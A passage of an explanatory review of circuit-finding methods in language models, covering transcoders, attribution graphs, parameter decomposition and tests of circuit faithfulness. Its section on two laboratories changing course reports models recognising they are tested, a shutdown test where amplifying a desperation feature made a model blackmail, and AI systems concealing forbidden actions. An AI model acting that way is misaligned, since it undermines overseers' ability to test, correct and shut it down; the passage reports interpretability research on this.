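$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparse activations over accuracy. With transcoders in place of the MLP sublayers, a later feature can read directly what an earlier one wrote. Feature $i$ contributes

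$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer at the same position. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights, like the virtual weight between two neurons.

For example, let $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$, and let feature $j$ have a bias of −1.5 and no other input. If feature $i$ has an activation of 4, it contributes 2, and feature $j$ has an activation of 0.5. If feature $i$ has an activation of 2, it contributes 1, which isn't enough to activate feature $j$. The connection is the same in both cases, but it affects feature $j$'s activation only when feature $i$'s activation is above 3.

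Likewise, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary gives that token's direct effect on the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore guess, without looking at any text that activates the feature, that it responds to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

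They trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as autoencoders at combining sparsity with accuracy. They also tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Of these, six transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context. The sample is too small to establish that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but there is no sign that they are harder.

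### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLP sublayers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP sublayer and every later one. If three successive sublayers strengthen the same information, ordinary transcoders may represent it with three similar features, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one, which makes the graph simpler.

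They then trace the computation on one prompt as an attribution graph:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each position.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, so that the sum matches the model again.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from this run.
4. Calculate how much each token embedding, active feature and error node directly contributes to every later feature and to the leading output logits.
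5. Remove nodes with little influence on the answer, and group features with similar roles.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between two features linear. The input to feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum over the earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s z_s\, w_{st} .$$

The weight $w_{st}$ includes the direct path and every path through attention heads. Leaving out the normalisation factor, a path from position $j$ to position $i$ through one head adds

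$$A_{ij}\; e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s$$

to this weight. The attention $A_{ij}$ changes with the prompt, so the weight $w_{st}$ changes too, even though the vectors and the OV matrix stay fixed. An attribution graph therefore describes how the model answered one prompt. To learn about a capability in general, researchers have to compare many graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer model. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* applies it to other models for which transcoders exist, and lets users set features to chosen values to test a graph. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

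### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this by using a memorised link between the two cities or by first working out that the state is Texas.

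In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

To test the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, because "Sacramento" is wrong for the prompt about Dallas and the researchers hadn't inserted that answer. The experiment doesn't show how much the original answer depended on this route rather than on the direct connection.

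According to a summary of the method on the website Knowledge Atlas, only about a quarter of prompts yield satisfying insight, and graphs are harder to interpret when a feature's role is to prevent an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

### Two features for green

A graph's usefulness also depends on how accurately its features are labelled. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example where this method fails. The prompt asks for the colour of grass, and two cross-layer transcoder features are active on the same token. Both respond to text about green and raise the logits of words related to green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red",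 while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

The two features differ in what they activate later. Feature A connects to features about the codes that programmers use for colours, while feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore predicted that feature A would matter if they asked the model for green's code instead. When they did, inhibiting feature A changed the model's answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

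The dot products $d_i \cdot e_j$ are not enough to find these connections, because two features can have a large weight between them and never be active on the same text. The researchers weighted each connection by how the two features activate together in real text. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer to a given prompt. Only one feature in each group did. A score of 0 means the model always ranked that feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

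| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it most, plus later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual labels were hardly better than chance on these deliberately difficult groups. Adding the later features helped, but a score of 0.355 with five candidates still corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

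### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph built with attention frozen can't show why a head attended where it did. For some behaviours, most of the mechanism consists of determining where heads attend. In the name-completion circuit, the graph would show "Mary" reaching the output through a name mover, but not how detecting the second "John" made that head attend to "Mary". In an induction head, it would show B copied to the output, but not the match between the current token and the token before B.

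The missing part is easy to write down, because the stream is a sum of feature outputs at both positions. Let features $p$ at position $i$ have activations $a_p$, and features $q$ at position $j$ have activations $b_q$. Leaving out error nodes, biases and scaling, a head's attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_p\, b_q\; d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q .$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. For example, suppose a feature meaning "this token is *Mrs*" has an activation of 3 at the current position, and a feature meaning "the previous token was *Mrs*" has an activation of 2 at an earlier position. If the QK matrix gives the pair a weight of 0.8, the pair adds $3 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ to the score. After the softmax, this multiplies the earlier position's attention by about 120 relative to positions without the match.

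Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used this expansion in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) to add explanations of attention to attribution graphs. The extra detail makes the graphs much larger. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single score has 10,000 terms, and the model computes one for every head and every pair of positions. Even a large term may not affect where the head attends, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores at different positions. If a pair of features adds 4.8 at every position, it has no effect.

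### Training a model with few connections

Researchers use transcoders to try to interpret models that are densely connected after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a circuit can consist of the model's own individual neurons, stream dimensions and weights.

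One of their circuits closes a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early MLP sublayer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its keys to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output in its values to copy the mark's type. This circuit does explain why the head attends to the opening mark.

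Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges some progress on such models but reports no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced ones.

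### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in an ordinary trained model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation based on a transcoder is hard to relate to the real network, because a transcoder is a different function that imitates the MLP sublayer's output. Researchers can't tell from such an explanation which weights to edit, or whether it will hold on other kinds of text.

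Their method, called VPD, writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top .$$

This resembles the singular value decomposition of a head, but VPD chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output. It can also use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so it can separate features in superposition. Each matrix's pieces, plus a remainder, add up to its original weights. VPD is trained to find simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any given text.

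The remaining pieces should be removable in any combination. Removing them all together isn't a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel. If two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same logit, removing both leaves it unchanged and makes them seem unimportant, but removing only one shifts it by 3. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, which can miss damaging ones. VPD searches for the most damaging combination, including partial removals, and trains the pieces so that removing them this way does little damage.

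Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Under standard training objectives, VPD needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy. It also produced less feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. The researchers also hand-edited the pieces involved in predicting emotions, which changed the model's behaviour as intended.

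The attention layers gave the most surprising result for circuit research, because their pieces typically span several heads. This is possible because the query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one tall matrix. A single piece can read one direction of the stream and write to the queries of many heads:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_Q^{1}\\ \vdots\\ W_Q^{H}\end{bmatrix} \approx \sum_c \begin{bmatrix} u_c^{1}\\ \vdots\\ u_c^{H}\end{bmatrix} v_c^\top .$$

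The key matrix splits in the same way. If we leave out position encoding, query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ together add

$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)\,(u_c^{h} \cdot u_{c'}^{h})$$

to head $h$'s attention score, apart from the usual scaling. The first two factors are the same for every head, and the third is how strongly that head uses the match. In one case, a query piece responded to certain forms of "to be", and a key piece combined with it to detect "it" followed by such a verb, as in "it is".

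In this model, a graph with heads as nodes would therefore split one computation into several parts. Each head is still a real unit because it computes its own softmax, but what it attends to may be only part of a pattern shared across the layer. Whether the same holds in much larger models is unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms.

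### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems relevant to the safety of very capable AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

The team was disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. It names several obstacles:

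- Learned features still reproduce activations with substantial error, and the team sees no sign that this will change.
- Other components compensate when researchers disrupt one, as the backup heads do, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.
- Models increasingly work through long written reasoning and repeated use of tools, so a single prediction explains less of their behaviour.

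Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than expected on practical tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it.

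Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't say that others should stop pursuing it. Its criticism applies more strongly to learned features than to circuits in general, because most of its practical comparisons tested whether features helped detect or change behaviour, not whether a graph correctly explained a computation.

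Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Its work had centred on a long-term plan to fully understand models' mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has given more weight over the past year to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment in circuit tracing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore need to inspect activations to notice problems they can no longer find in the text. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led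 to this. These developments make a partial explanation now more valuable than a complete one later, but they are not evidence against circuit tracing as a method.

Feature circuits can help with such investigations. In their work on similar-looking features, the Anthropic researchers examined several related to desperation. They used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had later connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

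## How far can a discovered circuit be trusted?

Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit reproduces 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Other reasonable tests of the same 26 heads give very different figures, so the result depends partly on how the circuit is tested.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such test:

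- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to intervene
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by ablating nodes. Ablating edges gave much higher scores. Ablating them only at the token positions the circuit specifies gave a median score well above 100 per cent, so on most prompts the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and inserting activations from other prompts generally gave lower scores than inserting averages. Some combinations of these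 methods gave scores below zero, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose a test has only two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Circuit's share | 67% | 200% | 133% |

Dividing the averages gives 3.0/3.5, or 86 per cent, while averaging the two percentages gives 133 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which is more stable because a prompt's percentage becomes enormous when the model's own logit difference is near zero. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. But dividing the averages hides how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

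A circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B shows how the inserted value can change what a score means. The model chooses between three sports. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves it right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Replacing its activations with those from another prompt reduces its accuracy to zero, because the other prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the inserted activations favour that sport. Both scores mean that no information about the original athlete got through.

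Scores far above 100 per cent are also a warning. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with about 3.5 times the full model's logit difference, and says the circuit probably lacks many features that work against the measured preference.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, not that faithfulness scores are useless. If everything outside the name-completion circuit is set to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If it is set to averages over similar sentences instead, those averages supply that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Different inserted values therefore give different scores, and neither score is wrong. This doesn't explain the variation between prompts, which occurs even when the method is fixed.

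### Self-repair

Ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the model behaves as it did before, but often it doesn't. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the leading token's logit before and after each removal. In one example, removing the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute substantially more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

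Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, responded differently, by lowering it less once the attention sublayer that had raised it was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

These responses affect what an ablation measures in different ways. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP sublayer reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which is the head's net effect in the intact model. Now suppose instead that a backup head adds 0.7 only when the first head is missing. Removing the first head again lowers the logit by 0.3, but that head contributed the full 1 in the intact model, so the ablation score understates its role.

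Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour by removing single heads from models running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit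 rose when they removed a head that had supported it.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which has no mechanism for detecting a missing head. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$. Every remaining contribution then counts for slightly more. With $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

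$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing that contribution gives a new logit of $1.02 \times 14.5 = 14.79$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Across many layers, normalisation compensated for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda call this figure rough because the ratio can take extreme values and they had to cap it between 0 and 100 per cent. They also describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Zero ablation disturbed the scaling most. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced $S$ on every token they examined, compared with 91 per cent of tokens under resample ablation.

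MLP neurons also contribute. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in one sublayer made up for 10 per cent of a head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The responsible neurons seem to vary with the prompt, since in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers looking for circuits only need to know whether a component is important, not exactly how important. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head with a real effect of 1 and a measured effect of 0.3 after repair still stands out from heads at 0.01. The argument is weaker for borderline components, because a head with an effect of 0.4 and no repair would rank above the head measured at 0.3. It is also weaker on narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete, as it was for GPT-2 small's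 three name movers. Path patching, or holding the normalisation factor fixed, avoids some of the problem.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also raises the question of whether a behaviour has only one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search completely. One was a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

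They enumerated the network's subnetworks and found many that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these also had several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of the inputs are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these interpretations, but in these networks it generally left more than one for the circuit as a whole.

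Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for each in several places.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy behaviour to match, and the networks have no attention heads or residual stream. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Circuit research is meant to establish what happens inside a network, and two explanations that agree on every test may still disagree about that. Accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network correctly could therefore leave the question unsettled.

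In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to mask edges only, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On name completion, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

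This overlap is small but about twice the chance level, since two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges. The researchers call it close to chance. They also repeated the search many times and with other methods.

| Method on name completion | Average size | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty, 20 runs | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
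| DiscoGP with random starting points, 20 runs | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| ACDC, testing heads in different orders | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to pick the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all the model's probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 |

Chen and colleagues explain the variety of circuits by noting that different sets of edges can add up to the same total. If four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, the pair 3 and 1 and the pair 2 and 2 both total 4 but share no edges. A model with tens of thousands of edges has a huge number of such combinations, and a circuit's total only has to be close enough to the full model's to produce the same name. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist, assuming that the edges' contributions add up roughly linearly.

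The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the variation between runs comes from a lenient test, which checks only which of two names has the higher probability. Both rows use Edge Pruning, but the share of an average circuit that appears in every run rises from 11 to 45 per cent when the circuit has to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the share rises because the stricter test retains edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task.

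The 11 edges in the first row show that the searches did converge on something. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges reached over 90 per cent accuracy on their own.

Chen and colleagues reduced them further, to a chain of three edges with 86.7 per cent accuracy. The chain runs from the embedding to the first MLP sublayer, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. In this chain its queries and keys receive no information, so it presumably attends equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name twice and the other name once, leaving the right name with the higher logit. If so, the chain finds the answer by a shortcut that barely resembles the full model's mechanism, and its accuracy is little evidence of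 how GPT-2 small does the task.

The researchers argue that no single edge in the chain is indispensable. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, although removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. They also found good circuits that used none of the three edges, but only by searching separately for each order of the two names. This agrees with Franco and colleagues' finding that the model uses different signals for the two orders.

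Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, but their evidence shows only that each circuit can do the task when everything else is set to zero. Learned masks can also create an ability the model lacked, as they did in Wei and colleagues' randomly initialised speech models, although those masks covered weights as well as edges.

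### Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

Two circuits could have different edges and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ circuits.

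Judged by their edges, the circuits looked specialised. Different bands gave different circuits, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other bands:

- Edges found for only one band generally improved performance on the other bands too.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.
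- The researchers could swap internal activations between frequency bands without disrupting the computation.

Repeated runs on the same band also gave different edges, with no corresponding difference in function. The researchers conclude that ACDC returns one of many equivalent subgraphs, and that small differences in the input can change which one it returns. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

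A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both edges and function. In the main experiment, the tests could reliably detect advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. They didn't cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

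The study also found that many evaluations can overrate a circuit because they keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so one selected edge can bring in 408 others. In the Pythia models, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected edges.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* agrees with Chen and colleagues that a discovered circuit isn't unique. But Chen and colleagues treat circuits with few common edges as distinct mechanisms, and the copying study shows that a difference in edges isn't enough to establish this. The study doesn't refute them, because its circuits came from ordinary searches and not from a search designed to make them differ. The three-edge chain may well be a different mechanism, but deciding whether the larger circuits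 are too would require examining what they compute.

Researchers can check whether a result holds when the method changes. Feldhus and colleagues retraced their judging circuits in two models with a second attribution method and found largely the same middle and late components, with overlap far above chance. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as switching from one half of the data to the other. These checks are stronger evidence for which components take part in judging than for any particular list of edges.

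### Which published circuits pass a statistical test?

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, uses three strict tests to check whether published circuits behave like ideal ones.

In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's. If they do, the remainder still contains information about the task. In the minimality test, the researchers look for useless edges by adding random paths to the circuit, measuring how much removing one of the added edges changes the result, and checking whether removing each original edge changes it more.

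| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two best-known circuits in GPT-2 small fail all the tests, but the tests are stricter in some ways than they sound. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit falls short of the model, not by how much. If the model's logit difference were 3.5 on every prompt and the circuit's were 3.4, the circuit would fall short every time and fail the test, even though it reproduces 97 per cent of the logit difference. A circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit fails the minimality test if it has even one unnecessary edge, however good the rest of it is.

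Passing these tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. All three treat the circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass because there were too few data to show a flaw. A circuit can pass the independence test even though the model doesn't need it. This would happen if the rest of the model gave the right answer with exactly the same score on every prompt, because its scores then wouldn't vary with the full model's.

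Shi and colleagues therefore also compare circuits with random ones, and they conclude that the published circuits are far from random parts of the model. This standard is less demanding, but it tests whether a circuit does better than a random one, which a raw faithfulness score doesn't show. Li and colleagues, for example, found that ablating random heads from the same layers removed only 2 to 7 per cent of their symbol-count effect, while ablating the heads they had selected removed about two thirds or more. That is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for the effect, though it doesn't show that they are the only heads that do.

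### Models with a known answer

Researchers can check a discovery method by running it on a model whose circuit is already known, such as one compiled with Tracr. Even then, which circuit counts as correct depends on the ablation used.

In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one edge carries only the tokens' positions from the input to an attention head. Setting this edge to zero removes the positions, and the model fails. Replacing its value with the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. A circuit found with zero ablation therefore includes the edge, while one found with resample ablation leaves it out.

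Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the correct circuit while testing methods that used resample ablation, so those methods were penalized for leaving them out. Miller and colleagues redid the comparison with a correct circuit that matched the ablation, and adapted two node-scoring methods to score edges. All three methods, including ACDC, then recovered the circuits of both Tracr models perfectly.

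Perfect recovery shows that the methods work under very favourable conditions. Compiled models lack most of what makes trained models hard to interpret. They have no shared dimensions or layer normalisation, and there is no reason to expect backup heads or a second route to the answer. Chen and colleagues add that such benchmarks assume each task has a single correct circuit.

Tan and colleagues tested their graph neural network on semi-synthetic models, which researchers train by gradient descent to follow a chosen program. This training makes them closer to ordinary models. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, but a network with that score can still rank many wrong edges near the top. If a model has 1,000 edges and 20 belong to the circuit, the average circuit edge would rank below about 53 edges that don't belong.

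Training a model to follow one program also discourages the redundancy that ordinary training seems to produce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids this by training its two-rule models only on the task, then using ablations to find which components each rule needs. The answer is less exact, because ablations can show that two rules use different groups of components but don't supply a complete list of correct edges. Self-repair can also distort their results, as in any other trained model.
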